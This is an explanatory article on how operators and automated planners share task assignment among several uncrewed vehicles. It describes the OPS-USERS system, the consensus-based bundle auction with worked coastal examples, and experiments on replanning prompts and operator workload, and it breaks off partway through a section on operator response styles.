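# How Operators and Automated Planners Jointly Reassign Tasks Among Several Uncrewed Vehicles

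## One operator, several vehicles and an automated planner

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board. An operator who supervises several of them has to keep working out which vehicle should do which task, in what order, and what to change when a vehicle fails, the weather turns or a new target appears. One approach pairs the operator with an automated planner, which is software that chooses the tasks, assigns them to vehicles and schedules them. The planner proposes a plan, the operator accepts, modifies or rejects it, and they repeat the process as the mission changes. Researchers have called this mixed-initiative planning and human-automation collaboration, among other names, and some of their papers call the planner an automated scheduler.

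Uncrewed vehicles typically need several operators each, often more than a comparable crewed vehicle, as Clare, Cummings and colleagues pointed out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The US Department of Defense has long wanted one person to run a mixed team of air, sea and land vehicles instead.

Better controls alone are not enough to let one operator manage several vehicles. An operator can already send an aircraft somewhere by clicking on a map, and the autopilot does the flying. But an operator with four vehicles has to do this for each one while also reading messages, looking at camera images and watching for alerts, and every switch between these jobs takes attention. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, cites earlier experiments in which poor division of attention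 contributed significantly to poor performance by people controlling several vehicles alone. The proposed solution is for the operator to decide which areas to search and which tasks are worth doing, while the software works out the routes and assignments. Clare describes this as a shift from vehicle pilot to mission manager.

### Too many plans to check

Dividing errands within a household is a small task-assignment problem. Suppose two people, each with a car, have three errands: collect a parcel, buy groceries and fetch a child from swimming. The parcel can go to either driver, which gives two choices. The groceries can then go before or after the parcel on that driver's list, or to the other driver, which gives three. The swimming pick-up can go in any of four places. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 plans, few enough for a patient person to check them all.

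With four drivers and ten errands, the same counting gives 4 × 5 × … × 13, or about 1.04 billion plans. Checking one every second would take 33 years. An eleventh errand multiplies the total by 14.

Real missions rule out many of these combinations. For example, a boat cannot search a hillside. They also make each remaining plan harder to judge, because when a vehicle reaches a task depends on its path and on what it did before. Clare classes the problem as NP-hard. In practice, this means no known method is sure to find the best plan for a large problem in a reasonable time, so planners usually look for a good plan that can be found quickly. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a planner in which the vehicles bid for tasks. It produced plans for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second.

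### Why planners are brittle

An automated planner ranks plans using a formula, called the objective function, that gives each plan a number, called the plan score. In the household example, the designer might choose total driving time, with less driving earning a better score. The best-scoring plan could then leave the child waiting outside the pool for forty minutes, because the formula doesn't count lateness. The designer can add a penalty for lateness, but the formula would still have no term for a flooded road or for a child who has a fever and should come home first.

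Engineers call this weakness brittleness. A brittle planner works well in the situations its designers had in mind but can fail badly in others, because it accounts only for the variables they chose to include. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, lists four sources: designers fail to anticipate a situation, simplify the problem on purpose to save money or time, misjudge how the system will behave, or implement the design wrongly. Clare adds that in a fast-changing mission, it may be hard to define "optimal" in one fixed formula. A mission can therefore go badly even when its plan scores highly.

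Smith calls the typical remedy, having a person make the final decision, a "safety valve." It works only if the person can add something useful to the computer's search and notices when the computer's answer is bad. Researchers had begun to test both conditions well before anyone applied the idea to teams of uncrewed vehicles.

### What people add to a search

The evidence on the first point comes largely from research on routing delivery trucks. In *Human-Guided Simple Search*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000) at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories gave a person control over a simple route-planning algorithm. The problem was to serve customers with trucks of limited capacity, each customer within a set time window. Simple searches get stuck at plans that no small change improves, even though a much better plan exists, and the person's job was to get the search moving again.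 The prototype was competitive with most previously reported systems on standard academic test problems.

That result did not show which parts of the work people did well. In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) split the work into parts and tested three experienced users on each, with schedules of 100 customers. In one task, the users guided the computer's search by marking which customers it could move to another truck and which routes it should leave alone. All three users' guided searches clearly beat an unguided search for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but by the end of two minutes only one user was still ahead.

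In a second task, users had to pick out by eye the customers whose reassignment would improve the schedule, which they found maddening. Random picks would have been right about 11% of the time. Two users were right 16% and 19% of the time, and the third did worse than chance. Users were much better at deciding when to stop the search. On average they stopped it after a little under a minute, with 74% to 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have brought. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have achieved 68%.

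So people seem to be useful for directing the search and judging when more computing is not worth the wait, and less useful for spotting individual fixes. Three users is a very small sample, though two novices trained afterwards also beat the unguided search on the focusing task. Scott and colleagues note that beating an unguided search does not prove that guided search beats every automatic method. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003), a survey of the same project, covers seven applications and reports that human guidance can improve powerful search algorithms as well as simple ones. Unlike a mission, however, the delivery problem did not change while people thought about it.

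### What people miss when the computer goes first

Airline pilots replan under more pressure because the aircraft is already in the air. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 of them to reroute flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning tool. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer filled in fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the outset.

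One of the four test cases was designed to give pilots a poor suggestion. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's default route ran between two severe thunderstorms because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who were shown this route without asking for a suggestion chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who could only sketch their own.

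Smith, McCoy and colleagues report the same study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four of ten pilots against one of ten, a gap that chance could easily produce. A different case gives firmer evidence that the suggestion shaped what pilots chose. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten pilots who sketched their own, a difference well beyond chance. Most of those who sketched chose routes farther from the storm, and their comments as they worked showed that they worried the forecast might be wrong. Both choices were acceptable in this case, so it is evidence that the suggestion influenced pilots, but not that it led them to worse routes.

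The pilots with automatic suggestions still considered alternatives on the Cheyenne flight. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either other group. Several ruled out the safer western route solely because of moderate turbulence near the end, then fell back on the computer's suggestion without examining it as closely. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this, and they seem right. Comparing alternatives did not help much when pilots gave one of them the benefit of the doubt. Smith, drawing on tests with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, likewise reports that a recommendation made early in a person's own thinking can steer them towards a poor decision.

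Without suggestions, the sketchers sometimes chose worse routes. In a case with two plausible ways round a storm, four of the ten chose the southern one, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the wind map. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketcher went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. The reason for having a planner is that people working alone miss good routes when there are many possible ones.

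### OPS-USERS and the limits of the operator's control

OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance) applied this kind of pairing to a team of vehicles in a fast-changing mission. A "UxV" is an uncrewed vehicle of any type. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aerospace company, built the system with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simulated mission, an operator supervises two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft as they search for an unknown number of moving targets, track those that are hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones. MIT and Aurora had worked together since 2006 on algorithms for dividing tasks among vehicles, according to Shephard Media's *Aurora Flight Sciences Awarded Office of Naval Research Contract*.

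In OPS-USERS, the operator approves a strategic plan, which lists the tasks for the whole team, and the planner cannot change it without the operator's consent. The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves in a tactical plan. They may change that division without the operator's approval, for instance when two vehicles can usefully swap tasks.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) use "replanning" to mean that an operator opens the planner's new proposal and compares it with the current plan, whether or not the operator then accepts it. Accepting the proposal puts it into effect. The operator can also modify it by asking the planner to fit in another task. If the operator rejects it, the vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved.

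None of these choices gives the operator manual control. The operator cannot steer an aircraft or send a particular aircraft to a particular target, however strong the case for it looks. Clare justifies this restriction by the complexity of the problem, the time pressure and the danger of overloading the operator. The system cannot be fully automated either, because only the operator may identify targets and approve weapon launches. The airline pilots could draw another route if they disliked the computer's, whereas an OPS-USERS operator who dislikes a proposal has to get a better one through the planner.

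The operator's trust in the planner therefore matters a good deal. Clare uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. According to Clare, operators with too little trust may spend excessive time replanning and adjusting the schedule, while too much trust has contributed to costly and deadly accidents in several fields. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it may not match what the operator does. A doubtful operator may approve a plan because there is no time to look for another, and one who trusts the planner may reject a plan because a message has just changed the priorities.

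Workload is easier to record. The usual measure in the OPS-USERS experiments is utilization, the share of mission time that an operator spends on active tasks. Clare and colleagues counted time spent creating search requests, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, exchanging chat messages with a command centre and replanning. Utilization excludes monitoring, so an operator who spends a minute studying the map to work out where a lost target has gone is recorded as idle, and a low figure does not necessarily mean an easy mission. Operators in the same experiment also rated their workload and confidence from 1 to 5 after each session.

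## How the planner divides tasks among the vehicles

In OPS-USERS, a ground-station program called the central mission manager works out which set of tasks the team could handle. Once the operator approves the tasks, each vehicle's onboard planning computer works with the others to make the tactical plan, including the order of each vehicle's tasks.

The central mission manager tests a list of tasks by running its own copy of the vehicles' task planner. If the operator asks for an extra search in the north-east, the program tries to assign the whole list again. A task may not fit because the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or because higher-priority tasks already occupy them. The plan score the operator sees at this stage is a forecast. Clare and colleagues explain that it is based on how the planner predicts the vehicles will bid for the tasks. The actual bidding takes place after approval.

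Cummings and colleagues give several reasons for letting the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves instead of having the ground station send each one its orders. Two vehicles can swap tasks by radio faster than they can get an answer from the ground, and they can carry on with an approved plan if the link to the ground fails. Each added vehicle also adds computing power, and the team can still plan if it loses any one vehicle.

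The planner schedules refuelling as well as searching for, tracking and destroying targets. Tracking is intermittent so that one vehicle can watch several targets. When a vehicle leaves a target, it creates a later tracking task, timed by how fast uncertainty about the target's position will grow. Refuelling is a hard constraint on every plan, though a vehicle may refuel early if that lets it do more overall. The original objective function rewarded plans for assigning many tasks, weighted by priority, and for losing little time switching between them.

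### The auction

The vehicles divide the approved tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). They bid on tasks without a central auctioneer. A vehicle's bundle is the list of tasks it currently claims, and the algorithm alternates between building bundles and resolving conflicts between them.

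While building its bundle, a vehicle works alone. For each task it does not yet hold, it calculates how much the task would add to its own score:

bid = best score with the task somewhere in the route − score of the route without it

The vehicle tries each new task at every position in its route and uses the gain from the best one. It then sets aside any task for which it has already recorded a higher bid from another vehicle, and adds the remaining task with the largest gain to its bundle. It repeats the calculation with that task in the route until the bundle is full or no task is left that it can win. It stores both the order in which it added the tasks and the order in which it will carry them out, because the two may differ.

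Next, neighbouring vehicles exchange their records of the highest bid on each task and who made it. Timestamps show which information is newer. Each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also drops every task it added afterwards, because its bids on those tasks assumed that the lost task was in its route. The vehicles then add tasks and exchange records again until no conflicts remain. For the auction, they need one another's bids but not the positions or routes used to calculate them.

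An example shows why a vehicle must drop the later tasks too. Two aircraft fly at one kilometre a minute along a straight coast. The harbour is at 0 km, aircraft A at 30 km, the lighthouse at 50 km, aircraft B at 60 km and the bridge at 105 km. The harbour, the lighthouse and the bridge each need one visit, worth 100 points minus one for each minute the aircraft takes to arrive. Each aircraft can hold two tasks and does not bid on a task that would lower its score.

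Aircraft A can reach the lighthouse in 20 minutes, which would earn 80 points. The harbour would earn 70 and the bridge 25, so A adds the lighthouse first. With the lighthouse in its route, A would reach the harbour only after 70 minutes, so its bid for the harbour falls to 30. That is still higher than 25 for the bridge, so A adds the harbour next.

Aircraft B is closer to the lighthouse and bids 90 for it. The harbour lies further along in the same direction, so it is worth 40 to B whether or not B visits the lighthouse first. The bridge lies the other way, so its value to B drops from 55 on its own to 35 after a trip to the lighthouse. B therefore adds the harbour.

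| Round | A's bids | B's bids | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighthouse 80, harbour 30 | Lighthouse 90, harbour 40 | A drops both tasks |
| 2 | Harbour 70 | Lighthouse 90, harbour 40 | B drops the harbour |
| 3 | Harbour 70 | Lighthouse 90, bridge 35 | No conflicts |

A's first bid for the harbour was low only because it included a detour to the lighthouse. After A loses the lighthouse and recalculates, it bids 70 and takes the harbour from B. B can then add the bridge. The final plan sends A to the harbour and B to the lighthouse and then the bridge, for 70 + 90 + 35 = 195 points, the highest possible total here. If A had not recalculated, B would have kept the harbour and A would have flown to the bridge, for 155 points.

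### What the proof guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the auction always ends in a conflict-free assignment with a guaranteed minimum quality.

The scoring must have diminishing marginal gain, which means that adding one task to a bundle never makes another task worth more. In the example, the lighthouse lowered the harbour's value for A and left it unchanged for B, both of which are allowed. A delivery that is worth nothing until the same vehicle has collected the parcel would break the rule.

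The network must be connected, so that a message from any vehicle can reach every other one, through relays if necessary. If the network also stays unchanged and the vehicles bid in synchronized rounds, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks the team can take multiplied by the largest number of radio hops between any two vehicles. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) sets out this bound. In the coastal example, the bound is three tasks times one hop, or three rounds, and the auction took three. Four vehicles with room for ten tasks between them would need at most ten rounds if all were in direct contact, and at most thirty if they were linked in a chain.

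Buckman, How and Choi explain in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* that the auction gives the same result as a central computer repeatedly picking the most valuable remaining pairing of vehicle and task. This method is called greedy, and it can miss better combinations. Suppose each of two aircraft can take one task. The first would score 100 at site A or 99 at site B, while the second would score 99 at site A and nothing at site B. The auction sends the first aircraft to site A, for a total of 100, although sending it to site B and the second to site A would total 198. With diminishing gains, the greedy total is never less than half of the best possible score.

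Sao and colleagues add that the half-of-best bound requires the vehicles to have accurate information. When the vehicles' information differs, CBBA still reaches a conflict-free plan, but the plan could be worse. The bound also covers only the plan's score, not mission success. Cummings and colleagues mention only a connected network as a condition for CBBA's guarantee of a conflict-free plan. The half-of-best bound applies to OPS-USERS only if its objective function also has diminishing gains.

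Other researchers have extended the method to tasks that the basic auction handles poorly. Ponda, Redding and colleagues, in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, added time windows, fuel costs and vehicles with different abilities. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, handled tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, another task is done. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies CBBA to satellites. Its scores do not strictly diminish, so the planner adjusts the bids so that the auction still converges.

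OPS-USERS plans greedily in exchange for speed, and it can plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second because the auction requires relatively few tests. To build a bundle from nothing, a vehicle tests ten tasks in one position each, then nine tasks in two positions each, then eight in three, and so on, for at most 220 tests. Four vehicles going through ten full rounds would make 8,800 tests.

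### Searching in spare time

The auction handles tasks that are already on the task list, but much of an OPS-USERS mission consists of looking for undiscovered targets. Vehicles do most of this searching during gaps in their schedules. If a vehicle has to leave at once to reach its next task on time, it takes the quickest route that avoids obstacles. If it has time to spare, it either waits near its last task or searches, depending on what the operator chose for it before the mission. *Increasing autonomy of UAVs* (How, Fraser and colleagues, 2009) describes the same use of spare time in an earlier system for searching and tracking. Every task that fills a gap in the schedule leaves less time for searching.

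The planner uses a probability map to decide where each vehicle searches. It divides the area into cells and gives each one a probability of containing at least one undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes part of a cell, the planner multiplies the cell's probability by the fraction that the vehicle did not see. For example, a probability of 20% falls to 5% after a vehicle sees three-quarters of the cell.

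Because targets move, the planner also spreads probability between neighbouring cells. In each time step, the chance that a target moves from one cell to a given neighbour is

(target speed × length of the time step) ÷ (number of open neighbouring cells × distance to that neighbour)

For a target moving at 2 metres a second, with four open neighbours 100 metres away, this gives 0.5% per neighbour each second, or 2% in all. Someone has to estimate the speed before the mission. Over time, probability spreads back into areas the vehicles have already searched, so searching them again becomes worthwhile.

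Each vehicle compares possible routes four waypoints ahead and takes the one with the highest total probability of revealing a new target. Cells that another vehicle's planned path will already cover don't count toward the total, so the vehicles tend to spread out. Looking further ahead would mean comparing exponentially more routes. With five directions to choose from at each step, four waypoints give 625 routes and eight give 390,625. The vehicles replan once a second, and Cummings and colleagues found four waypoints sufficient at that rate.

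The short look-ahead is a weakness because a vehicle may keep searching nearby cells of modest value while a much more promising area lies just beyond its fourth waypoint. The operator can correct this by creating a search task in the distant area, which then enters the auction like any other task.

The map also covers targets that the team has found and then lost. While no vehicle is watching a tracked target, the uncertainty about its position grows in proportion to its last known speed. When the uncertainty becomes too large, the planner counts the target as lost and returns it to the pool of targets to search for.

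### What the planner assumes

The probability map deals with uncertainty about targets. The planner has no equivalent for uncertainty about the vehicles or their tasks, and it relies on several other assumptions:

- Each vehicle's position, health and abilities are as recorded, and it will carry out its scheduled tasks as planned. No plan loses points for depending on an aircraft whose engine might fail.
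- The map of terrain and fixed obstacles is correct from the start.
- Targets move at roughly the speed estimated beforehand and do not react to the vehicles. A target that hides when an aircraft approaches does not fit the model.
- If a vehicle observes a whole cell and detects nothing, there is no undiscovered target in it. The cell's probability falls to zero, which is right only if the sensors never miss.
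- The vehicles can communicate well enough to agree on who won each task.
- The objective function describes what the mission needs, including how much each priority level should count.

The simulated missions made several of these assumptions true. Cummings and colleagues used indestructible vehicles and targets that followed preset paths regardless of what the vehicles did. In Clare and colleagues' experiment on changing the objective function, the sensors produced no false alarms and missed no targets. The results therefore come from conditions that suited the planner, at least in terms of vehicles and sensors.

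### When a new task arrives

When a new task arrives, the vehicles have to settle how much of their existing plan to reopen. Buckman and colleagues compare the two established approaches. The vehicles can keep all their tasks and bid only on the new one, which is fast because the task announcement and the bids only have to cross the network. Or they can release all their tasks and rerun the whole auction, which gives them the most freedom to change the plan but may take as many rounds as the original auction did. Buckman and colleagues' own method, CBBA with partial replanning, lets the vehicles release some of their tasks and keep the rest.

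Suppose that, just after the coastal auction, someone reports a flare at 110 km, worth 130 points minus one for each minute of delay. B could get there sooner than A, but its bundle is full. A has room, but adding the flare to its trip to the harbour would lower its score in either order. If the aircraft keep all their tasks, neither goes to the flare. If each first releases the task it added last, A takes the harbour back, while B gives up the bridge and takes the flare for 60 points. The total rises from 195 to 220.

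A vehicle can release only its lowest-bid tasks, which are also the ones it added last. Releasing an early task would undermine the later bids that depended on it, and the vehicles might never agree.

Even so, the aircraft could cover all four places and score 245 instead of 220 if A visited the lighthouse and then the harbour, and B visited the bridge and then the flare. A completely new auction would miss this plan too, because B's bid of 90 for the lighthouse beats every other bid at the start. In OPS-USERS, an operator who noticed the better plan could not impose it directly.

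Buckman and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated missions in which eight aircraft had 80 tasks and eight more tasks arrived one at a time. Keeping all the existing tasks took the fewest rounds, and a full restart took the most. Partial replanning, which released 24 tasks, fell in between when it released those with the lowest bids across the whole team. It was slower when it released an equal number from each aircraft, and sometimes took as many rounds as a full restart. Partial replanning generally produced scores closer to those of a full restart than keeping all the tasks did. The scores varied a lot, partly because the full restart is itself greedy and does not always find a good plan.

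More recent work has concentrated on reducing communication. In the original CBBA, every vehicle broadcasts in every round. Sao and colleagues have vehicles broadcast only when their record of bids or winners has changed, so A would not broadcast in the third round of the coastal auction. In simulations with 5 to 50 vehicles, this cut messages by up to 52% without changing the quality of the assignment. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) applies a similar idea to missions in which tasks appear unexpectedly and robots break down. Events such as a failed action or a newly discovered target start a negotiation, and the robots negotiate more often when there is more conflict over tasks. In simulations, this method completed about as many tasks as methods that communicate much more, often with about a tenth of the network traffic.

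For a team of four, staying connected probably matters more than saving messages. In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated rescue aircraft with a radio range of 250 metres, so the team kept splitting into groups that could not reach one another. Their planner keeps assigning tasks during flight, favours tasks near each aircraft's own area and prevents jobs in progress from being reassigned when two groups reconnect. The aircraft completed about 80% of tasks, roughly seven percentage points more than with CBBA's rules applied in the same way during flight, but they sent more messages and made some unnecessary trips.

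Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested six methods with ten targets and a team of four robots, the same size as the team in OPS-USERS. As communication got worse, a version of CBBA that lets robots bid at different times could no longer reliably produce a workable, stable assignment before the mission. Two other methods remained reliable in every condition. In one, each robot predicts what some of its teammates will do, and in the other, each robot works out an assignment for the whole team.

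In OPS-USERS, the vehicles cannot start bidding on a new task until the operator has approved a plan that includes it. A faster or more robust auction would therefore reduce only part of the delay after something new happens.

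## From proposal to approval: what the operator can change

New tasks wait for the operator's approval, which comes at the end of a short cycle. While the vehicles carry out the current plan, the planner looks for a better one. When it finds a plan with a high enough score, a "Replan" button on the operator's map turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. In the version Clare describes, the new plan must score at least 5% higher than the current one. In the version Cummings and colleagues describe, it must score at least 10% higher.

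Without a threshold, prompts would come much more often. Cummings and colleagues report that the planner could typically produce a better-scoring plan about every 10 seconds, and that even a 1% gain counts as an improvement for planners of this kind. But the threshold depends only on the plan score, so an urgent task may add too little to light the button. The operator then has to replan without a prompt, which the system allows at any time.

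Pressing the button opens a comparison screen with three plans: the current one, the planner's latest proposal and a working plan. The working plan starts as a copy of the proposal, which the operator can edit to try out changes. For each plan, coloured shapes show roughly how much of the map the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would take on.

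The operator then either accepts the working plan or cancels and keeps the current plan. Accepting sends the vehicles a prioritized list of tasks to divide among themselves.

Clare and colleagues point out that while the operator decides, the vehicles carry on with the last approved plan and can still swap tasks, however often the prompts come. If the operator ignores a prompt, the vehicles therefore keep working, but from an older list of tasks.

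The operator may be unable to monitor the mission while using the comparison screen. Cummings and colleagues replaced the map with this screen in their experiment because they expected operators in the field to have only a laptop. A ground station with enough screen space can show both.

### Four ways to intervene

Clare lists four interventions: creating a search task, replanning, making a what-if assignment and changing the objective function. The operator decides when to make them. Clare excludes identifying targets and answering messages because the system prompts the operator to do them.

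To create a search task, the operator right-clicks on the map and chooses a priority and a time window. This adds the task to the list that the planner tries to assign. At first the operator receives only a notice encouraging a replan, because the task still needs approval. The request can fail if the planner can't fit it into the plan, or if the operator gets busy and never replans. An approved search may still find nothing, because the operator is guessing where the targets are.

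A later version of the system also had loiter tasks, which direct the armed aircraft to circle a chosen spot. Because the team has only one armed aircraft, a loiter task is probably the closest an operator comes to commanding a particular vehicle, though the planner still has to assign it.

When the operator asks for a new plan, the planner proposes one from the tasks currently waiting, without adding any. The proposal may leave out the task the operator cares about most. Its score is a forecast, so an accepted plan may turn out worse than predicted.

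A what-if assignment deals with the first of those problems. The operator drags an unassigned task into a box on the comparison screen, and the planner tries to build a plan that includes it. If it succeeds, the result becomes the working plan, and the display shows what the team would search and which tasks it would do. The operator can then see, for example, that an extra search in the north would leave less time for searching elsewhere.

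If the planner cannot fit the task in, the task pops back out of the box. The screen doesn't show whether the cause was too little time, too little fuel or competition from higher-priority tasks, so the operator has to work out whether raising the task's priority would help or whether no vehicle has enough fuel to reach it.

In 60 missions that Clare analysed, operators made a what-if assignment with 17% of the planner's proposals at the start of the mission. The share rose to about a third after the first five minutes and stayed there.

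The first three interventions leave the planner's scoring formula alone. Changing the objective function alters the formula itself, so every possible plan gets a new score. Clare and colleagues added this option for an experiment on changing objectives during a mission. The operator chooses from five quantities:

- the area the vehicles cover
- the share of search and loiter tasks assigned
- the share of found targets assigned for tracking
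- the share of eligible hostile targets assigned for destruction
- fuel efficiency

Each quantity that the operator selects gets a weight of 1.0, and the others get 0.05. The exception is the destruction of hostile targets, which gets zero unless the operator selects it. This prevents the planner from scheduling attacks that the operator did not ask for. The planner then proposes plans that score well under the new weights, and the operator still has to accept one.

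Changing the weights can undo an earlier request. If the operator gives priority to area coverage, the vehicles ignore the operator's search tasks, follow their own search patterns, and stop actively tracking the targets they have found. For example, an operator who creates a search task in the south and then selects area coverage alone, hoping to speed up the search, would cause the vehicles to ignore that task.

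### Who decides what

The operator and the automation share some decisions and keep others to themselves.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a target is hostile, friendly or unknown, and its priority | Operator |
| Whether to launch a weapon | Operator |
| Which tasks go into the strategic plan | Planner proposes, operator approves |
| Where to search | Vehicles in their spare time; operator through search tasks |
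| Which vehicle does each task, and in what order | Vehicles |
| Routes and avoiding obstacles | Vehicles |
| When to return to a tracked target | Automation |
| When to refuel | Automation |

Cummings and colleagues left target identification to people because mistakes could have severe consequences and automated recognition had made little progress by then. They fully automated refuelling to reduce the operator's workload.

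If the operator labels a target hostile, the system creates a task to destroy it, and the armed aircraft follows the target until the operator decides whether to launch a weapon. A wrong label could therefore send the aircraft after a harmless target, although the operator would still have to approve the launch separately.

In the version with a changeable objective function, the button for refusing a launch also relabelled the target as unknown. An operator who refused only because the current rules did not allow attacks had to remember to change the label back when the rules changed.

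### The standard test mission

Most of the evidence about this division of work comes from variations on one simulated mission. Clare and colleagues used a 20-minute version to test changeable objectives. In it, the operator supervises four uncrewed vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. Ten targets, either tanks or boats, start hidden and move constantly at about 5% of the armed aircraft's cruising speed. Three are hostile, three friendly and four unknown.

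The operator also exchanges chat messages with a simulated command centre. Sometimes the centre sends intelligence about the unknown targets, two of which are hostile and two friendly, and the operator should relabel them accordingly. At other times it asks for a search of a particular part of the map or checks how well the operator is following the mission.

Messages also set the rules of engagement, which give the mission's priorities and say when the operator may attack. In one version of the mission, they stay the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they change every five minutes:

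1. From the start, cover as much area as possible. Tracking has low priority, and attacks are not allowed.
2. From five minutes, search the south-east and south-west, then track known targets. Attacks are still not allowed.
3. From ten minutes, track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
4. From fifteen minutes, destroy all hostile targets.

A plan that suits the first five minutes can therefore be a poor one for the next five, even if every vehicle works perfectly.

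The researchers measured how much of the area the team covered, how many targets it found, how much of the time it tracked them and how many hostile targets it destroyed. To measure coverage, Clare divides the map into 4,150 equal cells and counts a cell as searched once a vehicle has passed through it. A team can score well on coverage and still miss a target that enters a cell after the vehicle has left.

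In other experiments, Cummings and colleagues ran shorter sessions of 10 minutes, and Clare and colleagues ran 15-minute sessions when they let operators adjust the timing of prompts. The students and researchers who took part in the 20-minute missions first worked through a set of slides, practised for 15 minutes and had to pass a five-question test. All 29 participants in the 15-minute sessions had used the system before, 16 in an earlier experiment and the rest in a practice session just beforehand.

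Operators had to fit their replanning around identifying targets, approving launches and handling messages. These jobs took about 30% of their time at the start of the 20-minute missions, according to Clare's analysis. The share generally fell later, because most target identifications and messages came early, but it rose briefly after ten minutes, when the rules changed to allow attacks.

### A search task waiting for approval

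The timeline below shows one request made when the rules change at five minutes. The times are invented, but the steps follow the design of OPS-USERS with a 5% threshold.

| Time | Operator and planner | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | The command centre asks for a search in the south-east. | They carry out the last approved plan. |
| 5:15 | The operator creates a search task, and a notice encourages a replan. | They continue with the same plan. |
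| 5:20 | An alert reports a new target. The operator studies the sensor image, labels the target unknown and gives it medium priority. | Two vehicles swap an approved tracking task. |
| 5:45 | The planner finds a plan that scores 6% better, and the button flashes. The operator is answering a message. | The boat returns to base for fuel. |
| 6:00 | The operator opens the comparison screen. The proposal includes tracking the new target but leaves out the search. | They continue with the last approved plan. |
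| 6:10 | The operator makes a what-if assignment, and the planner fits the search in. | They still have only the old list of tasks. |
| 6:20 | The operator accepts the working plan. | They receive the new list and bid on the tasks. The helicopter wins the search and heads south-east. |

No vehicle acts on the search task for the first 65 seconds. A vehicle might search part of the south-east while idle before then, but not because of the operator's request. Nearly all of the wait comes from the operator's other jobs and the time spent comparing plans, rather than from computing the assignments.

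With a 10% threshold, the button would not have flashed at 5:45. The operator would have had to remember the notice from half a minute earlier or wait for a plan with a larger gain. Cancelling at 6:20 would have delayed both the search and the tracking of the new target until a later plan.

The operator could instead have replanned at 5:15, as prompted, and the search might have started almost a minute sooner. But the new target appeared five seconds later, so tracking it would have required another replan. Replanning after every change would shorten waits like these but take more of the operator's attention. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse.

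## How often to replan: prompt rates, workload and mission performance

The OPS-USERS planner can find better-scoring plans far more often than an operator can usefully review them, so someone has to choose how often the system prompts the operator to replan. The MIT researchers first tested fixed intervals between prompts, then gave operators a dial to change the interval themselves.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

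In the fixed-interval experiment by Cummings and colleagues, 31 participants each ran three ten-minute missions. Prompts to replan came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (about 20, 13 or 5 prompts per mission). Participants could also replan without a prompt.

More frequent prompts raised utilization and worsened mission performance. The researchers set the intervals between prompts, so operators' own preferences for frequent prompts do not explain this result.

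The preset intervals did not determine how often people actually replanned. According to Clare and colleagues, at least a third of the participants ignored the intervals, and operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before replanning. People in the 120-second condition therefore received infrequent prompts but did as much extra replanning as they chose. That probably narrowed the gap between the conditions, and a group that replanned only every two minutes might have had quite different results.

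Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that the planner also frustrated about 35% of participants. Some did not understand what it was doing, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". An operator who expects the planner to have the wrong priorities has little reason to look at its proposals when a light prompts them to. But participants filled in the surveys after each mission, so a difficult ten-minute mission may have caused some of the frustration.

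### Consenters and dissenters

The researchers sorted participants by how they responded to the prompts. Nine were consenters, who replanned when prompted. Dissenters replanned on their own schedule, and mixed consenters fell in between.

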